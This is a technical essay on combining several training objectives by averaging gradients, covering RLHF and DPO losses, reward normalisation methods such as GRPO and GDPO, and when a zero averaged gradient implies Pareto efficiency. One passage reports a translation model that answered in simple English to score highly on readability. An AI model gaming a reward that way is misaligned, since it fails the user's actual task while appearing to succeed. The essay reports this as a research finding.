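# Averaging gradients over a distribution of preferences, and when the result is Pareto efficient

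## Many objectives and one training signal

Multi-objective training adjusts one AI system towards several goals at once. The goals may come from different people, from separate scoring models, or from users who want different amounts of caution from the same system. Each round of training can move the system in only one direction, so the developer needs some way to combine the goals. The simplest way is to work out which small change would best serve each goal, then average those changes, weighted by a probability distribution over the goals. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Whether averaging produces such an outcome depends on the shape of the goals and on how the developer picks the weights.

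### Loss, gradient and step

A neural network computes its outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called its parameters, written θ. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does at a task with its current parameters. Training changes θ to reduce the loss. Some objectives come as rewards, where higher is better, but maximising a reward r is the same as minimising the loss −r. From here on, every objective is written as a loss.

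The gradient of a loss, written ∇f(θ), is the list of its slopes at the current parameters, one slope per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step goes a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇f(θ)

Here η is the step size. For example, a toy model with two parameters, x and y, might have the loss (x−1)² + y², whose gradient is (2(x−1), 2y). At the point (0, 1) the loss is 2 and the gradient is (−2, 2), so a step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.2, 0.8), where the loss is 1.28. Further steps lead towards (1, 0), where the loss and the gradient are both zero. The gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current point, so a long step can overshoot and increase the loss.

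### How human preferences become a loss

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, so developers learn one from people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they ask people to compare responses, and train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, to predict those choices. Finally, they have the language model generate responses and adjust it to raise the scores. In reinforcement learning, the model being adjusted is called a policy, written π, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt.

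The third step normally includes a penalty for straying. Developers keep a copy of the model from before this step, the reference model π_ref, and maximise

expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for this KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy free to chase the score can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

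The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The best policy for the penalised objective has a known formula, and inverting it shows that any policy π implies a reward equal to β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this implied reward into the usual statistical model of comparisons gives a loss on the policy itself. Each gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for comparisons that the implied reward gets wrong.

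The DPO loss is an average over comparisons. If a dataset contains comparisons from several people, the loss is a weighted average of their individual losses, with each person weighted by their share of the data. A developer can therefore average over preferences without deciding to.

### Where several objectives come from

One source of multiple objectives is disagreement between people. Standard practice treats annotators, the people who compare responses, as interchangeable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this assumes there is a common truth about which response is better, and that conflicting judgments are noisy observations of it.

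The evidence for that assumption is weak. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so, the annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In a sample of these cases sorted by hand, length was the most common influence on the disagreement. For example, when a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, annotators split between a 356-word list of considerations and a 53-word reply. Errors in a response played a part in 14% of the sampled cases from the first dataset and 24% from the second, so carelessness explains some of the disagreement but far from most of it.

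People also differ on matters more fundamental than length. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among replies written to express different values. Their preferences varied widely within every country. In one example, a user writes about struggling with a loss, and some people would want a reply that affirms their faith while others would want a secular one. Work on serving such differences is called pluralistic alignment.

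A single annotator's ratings don't always reflect one consistent objective, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. In one of its two datasets, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs, and in the other on roughly a third. Some apparent conflicts between two people are therefore probably due to one person's inconsistency.

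Developers also create objectives by splitting a broad aim into parts. The experiments in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) use one reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. These two aims conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, each on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on only one kind. On one test, which pits a correct response against a superficially attractive one, the harmlessness-only models picked the correct response 65% of the time. The mixed models picked it 22% of the time, almost the same as the helpfulness-only models. All of these were small models from two older families, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones.

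A similar tension appears at much larger scale in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the data in one reinforcement-learning stage, alongside tasks that rewarded accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness. A fixed share of the data works much like a fixed weight on a loss. Over that stage, the rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to its starting value, while the rate of complying with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage, which merged this model with another, moved both rates back in the opposite direction. These changes don't prove that the trade-off was necessary, because a model can trade one objective against another even when it could still improve on both.

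The third source is attitude to risk. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, imagine an engineer who trains a medical model on data from hospitals across Europe, without knowing where doctors will use it. A cautious doctor would want the model to do as well as possible at the hospital where it does worst. Another doctor, who knows the local conditions, might care about the average. Singh and colleagues use conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, to place these attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the measure is the average loss over all hospitals, and at 1 it is the loss at the worst hospital. In between, it is the average loss over a group of the worst hospitals, which shrinks as the setting rises and includes about the worst quarter at 0.75. Each setting is a different objective, so there are infinitely many objectives for one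 model and one set of data.

### The averaged gradient

The same notation covers all these cases. Let λ label an objective: a person, a reward model or a point on the scale of caution. Each λ has a loss f_λ(θ), a member objective of the collection. Its gradient at the current parameters is the local gradient,

v_λ = ∇f_λ(θ)

A preference distribution Q says how much each λ counts. The averaged gradient is the expectation of the local gradients under Q:

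v_Q = E_{λ∼Q}[v_λ]

For two people with weights q and 1−q, this is q v_A + (1−q) v_B. For a continuous range of attitudes to risk, the sum becomes an integral.

If Q stays fixed throughout training, the averaged gradient is the gradient of a single weighted loss, J_Q(θ) = E_{λ∼Q}[f_λ(θ)], because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. This is ordinary training on one weighted sum of losses. If a developer instead chooses a new Q at every step, there is generally no single sum that the whole run minimises.

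The mathematics doesn't determine how to choose Q. It could be based on headcount or on someone's view of which objectives matter most, and in a merged dataset it often reflects who supplied the most labels. Singh and colleagues argue that spreading the weight evenly doesn't avoid the choice, because a uniform distribution expresses a definite belief that all the options are equally likely, not the absence of a belief. That seems right, and in practice an even spread over five reward models also changes as soon as someone splits one of them in two.

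### Efficient and wasteful outcomes

Now give the toy loss from earlier to a stakeholder A, and add a stakeholder B who wants something different:

f_A = (x−1)² + y²

f_B = (x+1)² + y²

A would most like the model to be at (1, 0), and B would most like it to be at (−1, 0). They disagree about x, but both want y to be zero.

One point dominates another if it is no worse for any member objective and better for at least one. A point is Pareto efficient if no available point dominates it. Many papers, including *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026), use the term "Pareto optimal" instead. The same definition applies when there are infinitely many objectives, with "any" and "at least one" ranging over all values of λ.

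In the example, the efficient points are exactly those with y = 0 and x between −1 and 1. Every other point is wasteful, because some move from it lowers both losses. If y is not zero, setting it to zero and leaving x alone lowers both losses by y². If y = 0 and x is greater than 1, moving back to x = 1 brings the model closer to both A's favourite point and B's, so both losses fall. If x is below −1, moving to x = −1 lowers both losses for the same reason.

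We still need to check that no point dominates a point on the segment. Suppose (x′, y′) is at least as good as (x, 0) for both stakeholders, with x between −1 and 1. Then x′ ≥ x, because (x′, y′) is no further than (x, 0) from A's favourite point, and x′ ≤ x, because it is no further from B's. So x′ = x, and any y′ other than zero would make both losses larger, which means (x′, y′) must be (x, 0) itself.

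| Point (x, y) | A's loss | B's loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0) dominates it |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 9 | (1, 0) dominates it |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | efficient |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | efficient |
| (−1, 0) | 4 | 0 | efficient |

The Pareto front is the set of loss vectors that efficient parameter settings achieve, with one loss per member objective. Here it is a curve from (0, 4) through (1, 1) to (4, 0), along which the square roots of the two losses add up to 2.

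A point meets the looser condition of weak Pareto efficiency if no available point is better for every member objective at once. Suppose a developer has only two models, one with losses of 1 for A and 2 for B, and the other with losses of 1 for both. The second dominates the first, since B gains and A loses nothing. But the first is weakly efficient, because A's loss is the same in both. In the example with x and y, the efficient and weakly efficient points are the same, because every dominated point there can be improved for both stakeholders at once.

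Efficiency is a minimal requirement. It rules out only points where someone could gain without anyone else losing, which is hard to object to. It does not determine who should gain. The point (1, 0) is efficient although it is ideal for A and leaves B with a loss of 4, and (−1, 0) is efficient although it does the reverse. An efficient point need not even be preferable to an inefficient one. At (0, ½) both stakeholders have a loss of 1.25, which is inefficient because (0, 0) would give each of them a loss of 1. But someone who cares about equal treatment might still prefer (0, ½) to (1, 0), and that preference is consistent with the definition of efficiency.

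With equal weights, the local gradients at (0, 0) are (−2, 0) for A and (2, 0) for B. They cancel, so training stops, though either gradient alone would keep the model moving. This point is Pareto efficient, so neither stakeholder could gain from further training without the other losing. The losses of real networks are far less tidy, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that training on a weighted loss may miss directions that would improve every objective. This raises two questions about averaging. How does a step along the average affect each objective, including those with little weight? And if some choice of weights makes the average zero, a condition known as Pareto stationarity, does it follow that no objective can be improved without worsening another?

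## What one averaged step does to each objective

### The averaged gradient and the average loss

For a continuous range of member objectives, such as the scale of caution, the average loss J_Q is an integral, and the identity between its gradient and the averaged gradient reads

∇ E_{λ∼Q}[f_λ(θ)] = E_{λ∼Q}[∇f_λ(θ)]

Swapping the derivative and the expectation like this is valid if, throughout some neighbourhood of θ, the expected loss is finite, f_λ is differentiable for all λ outside a set of probability zero, and the length of ∇f_λ is at most M(λ), a bound that is the same across the neighbourhood and has a finite expectation under Q.

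Without the bound, the averaged gradient can differ from the gradient of the average loss. One example has a single parameter θ, λ uniform between 0 and 1, and losses f_λ(θ) = (θ³/λ²) e^(−θ²/λ). Every loss has slope zero at θ = 0, so the averaged gradient there is zero, but the average loss is θe^(−θ²), which has slope 1 there. The two differ because the steepest slopes near zero grow like 1/λ as λ shrinks, and 1/λ has no finite average.

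Such cases are rare in practice. Singh and colleagues assume that each loss is continuously differentiable near the current parameters. The loss for each of their attitudes to risk is a weighted average of the hospitals' losses, so its gradient is never longer than the longest hospital gradient, and the bound holds automatically. This loss can have kinks only where two hospitals have exactly the same loss.

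A developer can descend on J_Q by drawing a few values of λ from Q at each step and using only their gradients, which gives the right direction on average.

### Who gains and who loses

Write g for the averaged gradient. A short step from θ to θ − ηg changes the loss of member λ by approximately

−η v_λ·g

where the dot product v_λ·g multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors are less than 90 degrees apart and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. The expectation of v_λ·g under Q is g·g, so the average loss falls by about η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

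So a short enough step harms member λ if v_λ·g is negative and doesn't if it is positive. If the dot product is zero, the effect depends on curvature and is much smaller. Hu and colleagues call a direction non-conflicting if none of these dot products is negative. A plain average may not meet this condition. It can harm most of the members that have weight, but not all of them, because the dot products average to ‖g‖².

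With two members and a weight of q on A, the dot product for A is

v_A·g = q‖v_A‖² + (1−q) v_A·v_B

The first term is A's own contribution and is never negative. The step harms A when the gradients conflict and A's contribution is too small to offset the conflict, either because A has little weight or because its gradient is short.

The two stakeholders from the earlier example show this at the point (0.9, 0.1), near A's favourite point. A's gradient is (−0.2, 0.2) and B's is (3.8, 0.2), so with equal weights g is (1.8, 0.2). Their dot products with g are −0.32 for A and 6.88 for B, so A's loss rises by about 0.32η and B's falls by about 6.88η. The average loss falls by about 3.28η, which matches ‖g‖². However, a step of length η along −y would lower both losses by about 0.2η.

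These figures are first-order estimates, and curvature also affects the result of an actual step. With η = 0.1, the model moves to (0.72, 0.08). A's loss rises from 0.02 to about 0.085, roughly twice the predicted increase, while B's falls from 3.62 to about 2.96. A's weight would have to be at least 0.9 for a step from the starting point not to increase its loss.

A run of averaged steps can harm one objective along the way and still end at a Pareto efficient point. Here, further steps lead to (0, 0), which is Pareto efficient. A's loss there is 1, fifty times what it was at (0.9, 0.1), while B's has fallen to 1. The equally weighted average loss is lower, but that doesn't settle whether the trade is acceptable for A.

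### Large gradients outweigh stated weights

B's gradient at (0.9, 0.1) is about 13 times as long as A's, so their equally weighted average points in almost the same direction as B's gradient. This is partly reasonable, since B has much more to gain, but the length of a gradient also depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying B's loss by 10 doesn't change what B prefers, but it makes B's gradient ten times as long. An equal average then has the same direction as an average of the original gradients with weights of 1/11 on A and 10/11 on B. The resting point moves from (0, 0) to about (−0.82, 0), where A's loss is about 3.3 and B's, in the original units, is 0.03.

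Rescaling a reward therefore changes Q, even if the weights in the configuration file stay the same. Reward models have no natural unit, and there is no agreed unit for people's preferences, which is a moral problem as well as a technical one.

If two losses are equally far above their minima, the more sharply curved one generally has the longer gradient. For a loss of ½kx², the squared length of the gradient is 2k times the remaining gap, so a longer gradient doesn't necessarily mean more room for improvement.

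In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured this in language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They sampled tasks with equal probability, so no task had an advantage from a larger dataset. In a mixture of coding, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, the squared gradient for coding was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a mixture of three mathematical tasks, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times those of the others. Its gradients were therefore up to 5.7 times as long, as if arithmetic alone had a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

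The models did not learn more from the tasks with longer gradients. Arithmetic improved the least of the three after the halfway point. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with longer gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. They measured gradients only in the last attention block of each network, so the ratios may differ for the whole model. Still, tasks sampled equally often can clearly have very different amounts of influence on the update.

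### Normalising rewards before or after adding them

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a normalising step, and its position affects how much weight each objective gets. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model generates a group of responses to each prompt and the developer scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

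With several rewards r_k and weights w_k, the developer can add first and normalise the total R = Σ w_k r_k:

A = (R − mean R) / std R

Or the developer can normalise each reward separately and then add:

A = Σ w_k (r_k − mean r_k) / std r_k

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are added before they are normalised, the correlation between each reward and the final advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. This holds for large groups and uncorrelated rewards. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before adding makes both correlations 0.71, and changing the units of either reward then leaves the advantages unchanged.

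In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Adding the rewards before normalising them raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, when asked for readable Japanese, the model replied in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. Normalising each reward separately gave scores of 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred this version to the original model 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on the sum.

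Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, make a different case for separate normalisation. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response fails both tests. Adding the rewards before normalising gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one test or both. Normalising each reward separately gives ±0.71 for one pass and ±1.41 for two. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, contains a general proof that adding first gives the same training signal to different combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum. That seems a weak objection to adding first, because a weighted sum is meant to treat equal totals equally. Losing the difference between one pass and two is a real defect, caused by dividing by the standard deviation.

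Three papers from 2026 compare the two approaches. Liu and colleagues' full method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then rescales the totals across the batch of prompts. They averaged their tool-calling results over five runs. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses several runs per method, while *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports one trained model for each. The second objective was correct formatting in the tool-calling tests and a length limit in the mathematical ones.

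| Source | Task and model | Accuracy before training | Rewards added first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | AIME competition maths, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Four maths tests, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 47.8% | 33.2% | 42.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Five maths tests, Qwen3 4B Base | 25.8% | 39.0% | 13.4% |
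| Jiang and colleagues | Tool calling, Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8% | 58.4% | 60.1% |

GDPO did better in four of these five comparisons and collapsed in the other. Separate normalisation alone probably doesn't explain the collapse, because when Jiang and colleagues tested GDPO without the rescaling across the batch, accuracy was 38.8%, almost the same as for adding first. Either the rescaling or some detail of their set-up seems to be responsible. In contrast, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed without the rescaling.

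The two methods also differ on objectives other than accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' AIME test, the share of responses over the length limit fell from 91.5% before training to 10.8% with adding first and 6.5% with GDPO. In Jiang and colleagues' tool-calling test, GDPO was slightly more accurate but produced the correct format 68% of the time, against 76% for adding first.

Normalising each reward separately introduces its own bias. Suppose 8 of 16 responses earn a pass-or-fail reward. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap in advantage between passing and failing is 2. If 15 of the 16 earn it, the standard deviation drops to 0.24 and the gap grows to 4.1. The gap can therefore be about twice as large for a reward that the model almost always earns as for one that it earns half the time. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that an objective close to its maximum can keep a large influence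 when some of its rewards still vary.

Some researchers reject separate normalisation because the original scales may be deliberate. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes a robot-learning method that divides all the advantages by one shared number, which preserves their ratios. Jiang and colleagues' DVAO multiplies each standardised reward by its own standard deviation, which cancels the standardisation. Within a group, the result is the weighted sum again with a different divisor. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* objects more broadly that separate normalisation still weights rewards implicitly and does not resolve conflicts between their gradients.

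Leaving out the division doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues tried this with the sum of the rewards, and the trained model never produced the correct format. The difference in scale may well have contributed, since the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

The stated weights also control behaviour only loosely under either approach. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The effect was clear only at 0.25. Changing the reward worked better. When a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

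### When no fixed loss matches the steps

Developers can also normalise the gradients themselves. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for language models that scales every gradient to length 1 before averaging them with the user's weights. At (0.9, 0.1), with equal weights, this gives a direction of about (0.15, 0.38). A's loss now falls by 0.05η and B's by 0.63η. An equal average of two unit vectors never makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with either, so to first order the step harms neither member. This guarantee doesn't hold for three members, because two gradients that agree can outweigh the third.

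This protection has a cost, which is that the steps may no longer be the gradient of any fixed loss. In two dimensions, a smooth field of vectors can be a gradient only if its y-component changes with x at the same rate as its x-component changes with y. The difference between these rates is the curl. Take f = x² + 4y², whose gradient (2x, 8y) has zero curl. Dividing by its length gives

n = (x, 4y)/r, with r = √(x² + 16y²)

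The y-component of n changes with x at the rate −4xy/r³, and the x-component changes with y at the rate −16xy/r³. The curl is therefore 12xy/r³, which is about 0.17 at (1, 1). It is non-zero everywhere off the axes, so n is not the gradient of any function.

This problem doesn't arise with the losses of A and B, because each is a squared distance, and the normalised gradient of a squared distance is the gradient of the distance. Capping each gradient's length before averaging can cause the same problem as normalising it, but capping the length of the average can only shorten the step without changing its direction.

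With a single loss, non-zero curl does little damage, because the vector n still points the same way as the gradient of f, so short steps still reduce f. With several members, it can do more, because there may be no single quantity that every short step reduces. Suppose three stakeholders each want the model at a different corner of a triangle, and each loss is the squared distance to that corner. Anywhere inside the triangle, the developer can produce a step in any direction by choosing suitable positive weights. A rule that varied the weights with the model's position could therefore keep the model circling forever. No sensible developer would choose that rule, but requiring positive weights isn't enough to exclude it.

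If a member's weight depends only on its own current loss, the steps still follow the gradient of a fixed objective, with each loss stretched or compressed. Wang and colleagues multiply the weight of reward k by (1 − s_k)^γ, where s_k is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With that factor alone, the steps would still follow a fixed objective. The same can be true when dividing by the standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups, separate normalisation follows the gradient of Σ w_k · 2 arcsin(√p_k), summed over prompts, where p_k is the chance of earning reward k on a given prompt. Rewards with more than two values generally have no such formula, because their mean does not determine their standard deviation.

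Weights that depend on how all the other objectives are doing are more disruptive, because in general the run then doesn't optimize any fixed weighted sum. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) use such weights in *Beyond Compromise*. They reduce the penalty for harming one objective when the others gain enough from the same change, accepting temporary harm to a minority in the hope of escaping a poor compromise.

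If a rule multiplies each member's gradient by a positive number and the results sum to zero, the point is Pareto stationary. Dividing those numbers by their sum gives a preference distribution, and the averaged gradient under that distribution is also zero. This holds whether or not the rule's steps are the gradient of any function.

The argument holds only if each member's whole gradient is scaled by a single multiplier, and normalising rewards separately doesn't do this. It divides by a different standard deviation for every prompt, so the same reward counts for more on some prompts than on others. Even with only one reward, if the gradients from two prompts point in opposite directions, they can cancel after rescaling even though they didn't before, and training then stops at a point where the average reward could still rise.

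## What a zero average proves, and which inefficient points it misses

Training on an averaged gradient stops where the average is zero. If every loss is convex, a zero average rules out any change, large or small, that would lower every loss at once. Neural network losses are not convex, so a zero average rules out much less for them. Most methods for combining gradients still aim for this condition, so it matters which inefficient points meet it.

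### Pareto stationarity

With m member objectives, a point is Pareto stationary if there are weights q₁, …, q_m, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which

q₁v₁ + … + q_m v_m = 0

The weights can differ from the ones the developer trains with, and some may be zero. All the averages that such weights can produce form the convex hull of the local gradients. For two gradients, the hull is the line segment between their tips, and for three it is usually a triangle. A point is Pareto stationary if the hull contains the zero vector.

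Singh and colleagues extend the definition to a continuous range of λ. They call a point C-Pareto stationary if

∫ v_λ dq(λ) = 0

for some "probability density q". Taken literally, this is too strict, because a density can't put a positive amount of weight on a single value of λ. Suppose there are two hospitals, with losses (x−1)² and (x+1)² + 1. At x = 0 the losses are 1 and 2, and their gradients are −2 and 2. A doctor who cares only about the average loss (λ = 0) has a gradient of zero there. Since x = 0 is that doctor's only best point, it is Pareto efficient. Every doctor with λ above 0 puts more weight on the second hospital, where the loss is higher, and so has a positive gradient. Every density therefore gives a positive average, and the only distribution that gives zero has all its weight on λ = 0.

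So q should be allowed to be any probability measure, including one concentrated on a single λ. Singh and colleagues evidently intend this, since one of their proofs puts all the weight on one value.

The continuous version also needs the set of λ to be compact, which for a range of numbers means bounded and including its endpoints, and v_λ to vary continuously with λ. The scale of caution from 0 to 1 meets both conditions wherever no two hospitals have equal losses. To see why the endpoints matter, let λ run from 0 up to but not including π, with v_λ = (cos λ, sin λ). No average of these vectors is zero, because (1, 0) has no exact opposite among them. But no direction improves every member either, so the two descriptions of stationarity are not equivalent here.

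### No direction improves every member

Under these conditions, a point is Pareto stationary exactly when no direction improves every member to first order, meaning that no vector d has v_λ·d < 0 for all λ.

One half of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the averaged gradient under Q is zero, and some d has v_λ·d < 0 for every λ. Then the average of v_λ·d under Q is negative. But that average is the dot product of d with the averaged gradient, which is zero, so no such d exists.

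For the other half, suppose the point is not stationary, and let g be the shortest vector in the hull. It isn't zero. For any member λ and any t between 0 and 1, the vector g + t(v_λ − g) is a mixture of g and v_λ, so it is also in the hull and is at least as long as g:

‖g + t(v_λ − g)‖² ≥ ‖g‖²

Expanding the left side and dividing by t gives 2g·(v_λ − g) + t‖v_λ − g‖² ≥ 0. Letting t shrink to zero leaves

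v_λ·g ≥ ‖g‖² > 0

A short step along −g therefore lowers the loss of every member. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2025) uses Gordan's theorem, a classical result about systems of linear inequalities, to prove the same equivalence for finitely many objectives.

The length of g is the standard measure of how far a point is from being stationary:

γ(θ) = min over Q of ‖E_{λ∼Q}[v_λ(θ)]‖

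It is zero at Pareto stationary points and positive everywhere else. Some training methods recompute g at every step and move along −g.

Stationarity is therefore necessary for efficiency. If a point is not stationary, a step of −ηg lowers every loss by about η‖g‖² or more. With finitely many members, some step is short enough to work for all of them. With infinitely many, the workable step might shrink towards zero across members, but this can't happen if the gradients are continuous in λ and θ together. In both cases, some nearby point has a lower loss for every member, so the original point is not even weakly efficient. *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) credits this result to Maruşciac in 1982, and Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, cite a 1980 paper by Mukai.

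All this assumes that the parameters can move in any direction. For example, if x can't be negative and the only loss is x, then x = 0 is the best point even though the gradient there is 1. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) handles constrained training by considering only the directions that the constraints allow.

### Convex losses

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss is never lower than its tangent, so for any other point θ′,

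f_λ(θ′) ≥ f_λ(θ) + v_λ·(θ′ − θ)

Suppose the averaged gradient at θ is zero under some Q. Averaging both sides under Q removes the last term and leaves J_Q(θ′) ≥ J_Q(θ), so θ minimises the weighted loss over the whole parameter space. A point that was better for every member would have a lower weighted loss, so no such point exists and θ is weakly efficient. For convex losses, γ = 0 is therefore an exact test of weak efficiency.

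Guaranteeing full efficiency takes an additional condition, such as strict convexity, where the line between any two points on the graph lies strictly above the graph except at the ends. The inequality above is then strict, so every other point has a higher weighted loss and must be worse for at least one member. Only one member with positive weight needs to have a strictly convex loss.

The other sufficient condition is that every weight is positive. If θ′ dominated θ, no term of the weighted sum would rise and at least one would fall, so J_Q(θ′) would be lower than J_Q(θ). That is impossible because θ minimizes J_Q. This condition is easier to arrange, because a developer who trains on a fixed average chooses the weights but rarely the curvature. So if the losses are convex and the fixed average gives every member positive weight, any point where the average gradient is zero is fully efficient.

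With a continuum of members, no distribution can give every λ a positive probability. Two conditions together can replace that requirement. Q must have full support, meaning that every interval of λ, however short, has positive probability, and the losses must be continuous in λ. If moving to θ′ helps one member, then by continuity it also helps members with nearby values of λ, and together these members have positive probability.

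If the losses are not continuous in λ, a zero average gradient does not guarantee that a point is Pareto efficient. Suppose every member has loss x² except the one at λ = ½, whose loss is x² + y². At (0, 1) the average gradient under a uniform Q is zero, but moving to (0, 0) would lower that one member's loss without changing the others. The average does not reflect this improvement because λ = ½ has probability zero under Q.

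### Points where every member could do better

In deep learning, Hu and Yu note, even ordinary convexity is rare. Without it, a zero average can occur at a point that is bad for everyone. Suppose A's loss is

f(x) = x⁴/4 − x³/3 − x²

and B's is 2f(x). The two agree about everything. The gradient of f is x(x+1)(x−2), which is zero at three points.

| x | A's loss | B's loss | Shape of both losses |
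|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.42 | −0.83 | local minimum |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | local maximum |
| 2 | −2.67 | −5.33 | lowest point |

At x = −1 both gradients are zero, so every weighted average of them is zero and reweighting A and B can't move training away from this point, even though x = 2 is much better for both.

The point x = 0 is also Pareto stationary, even though an arbitrarily small step in either direction helps both members. Stationarity is therefore necessary for local efficiency but not sufficient, which contradicts a common description of it. *Accelerating Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimisation via Predictive-Gradient Catalysts* (2026) describes the condition as guaranteeing local efficiency, and Singh and colleagues write that, intuitively, C-Pareto stationarity "corresponds to local C-Pareto Optimality".

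Gradient descent rarely stops at a local maximum, since any small disturbance moves it away. But the same failure can also occur where members conflict. Suppose A's loss is x − y² and B's is −x − y². At the origin, their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel under equal weights. Changing y in either direction lowers both losses, but the gradients don't show this because the gain comes entirely from curvature.

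Conflict between members' gradients at a resting point is a poor guide to whether the point is efficient. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) uses the term "conflict equilibria" for points where opposing gradients cancel although no individual gradient is zero. Its example has losses ½θ² and ½(θ−1)², whose gradients at θ = ½ are ½ and −½. That point is efficient, as is every point between 0 and 1. At x = −1 in the table, every member's gradient is zero, yet every member is badly off.

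A curvature test would rule out x = 0, but not x = −1, where both losses curve upwards. To get from −1 to 2, training has to pass through points where both losses are higher, and measurements at −1 can't show what lies beyond them. Testing for efficiency would require comparing a point with every other available point. *A Tale of Two Problems* notes that finding even weakly efficient points is NP-hard in general for non-convex losses, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) cites the need for global comparisons as its reason for settling for stationarity.

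### A proof that needs convexity

The same example is a counterexample to Proposition A.3 in the appendix of Singh and colleagues' paper. According to the proposition, if the losses are smooth and a point is not Pareto efficient, there is a vector w with w·v_λ ≥ 0 for every λ and w·v_λ > 0 for at least one, so moving along −w is a first-order improvement for someone and harms nobody. No such w exists at x = −1, because every gradient is zero there and so is every dot product.

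The proof starts from a point ξ − εw that dominates ξ. It expands each loss around ξ to get w·v_λ ≥ εR, where R stands for the higher-order terms, then lets ε go to zero so that the right side vanishes. But the point is known to dominate ξ only for one particular ε, and shorter steps in the same direction may not improve on ξ. From x = −1, the full step of 3 to x = 2 improves both losses, but a step of 1 to x = 0 makes both worse.

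Convexity repairs the argument. If θ′ dominates θ, the tangent inequality gives

v_λ·(θ′ − θ) ≤ f_λ(θ′) − f_λ(θ) ≤ 0

for every λ, with a strict inequality for any member that gains. Then w = θ − θ′ has the required properties. This covers linear regression with squared error, for instance, because conditional value-at-risk preserves convexity. It doesn't cover neural networks.

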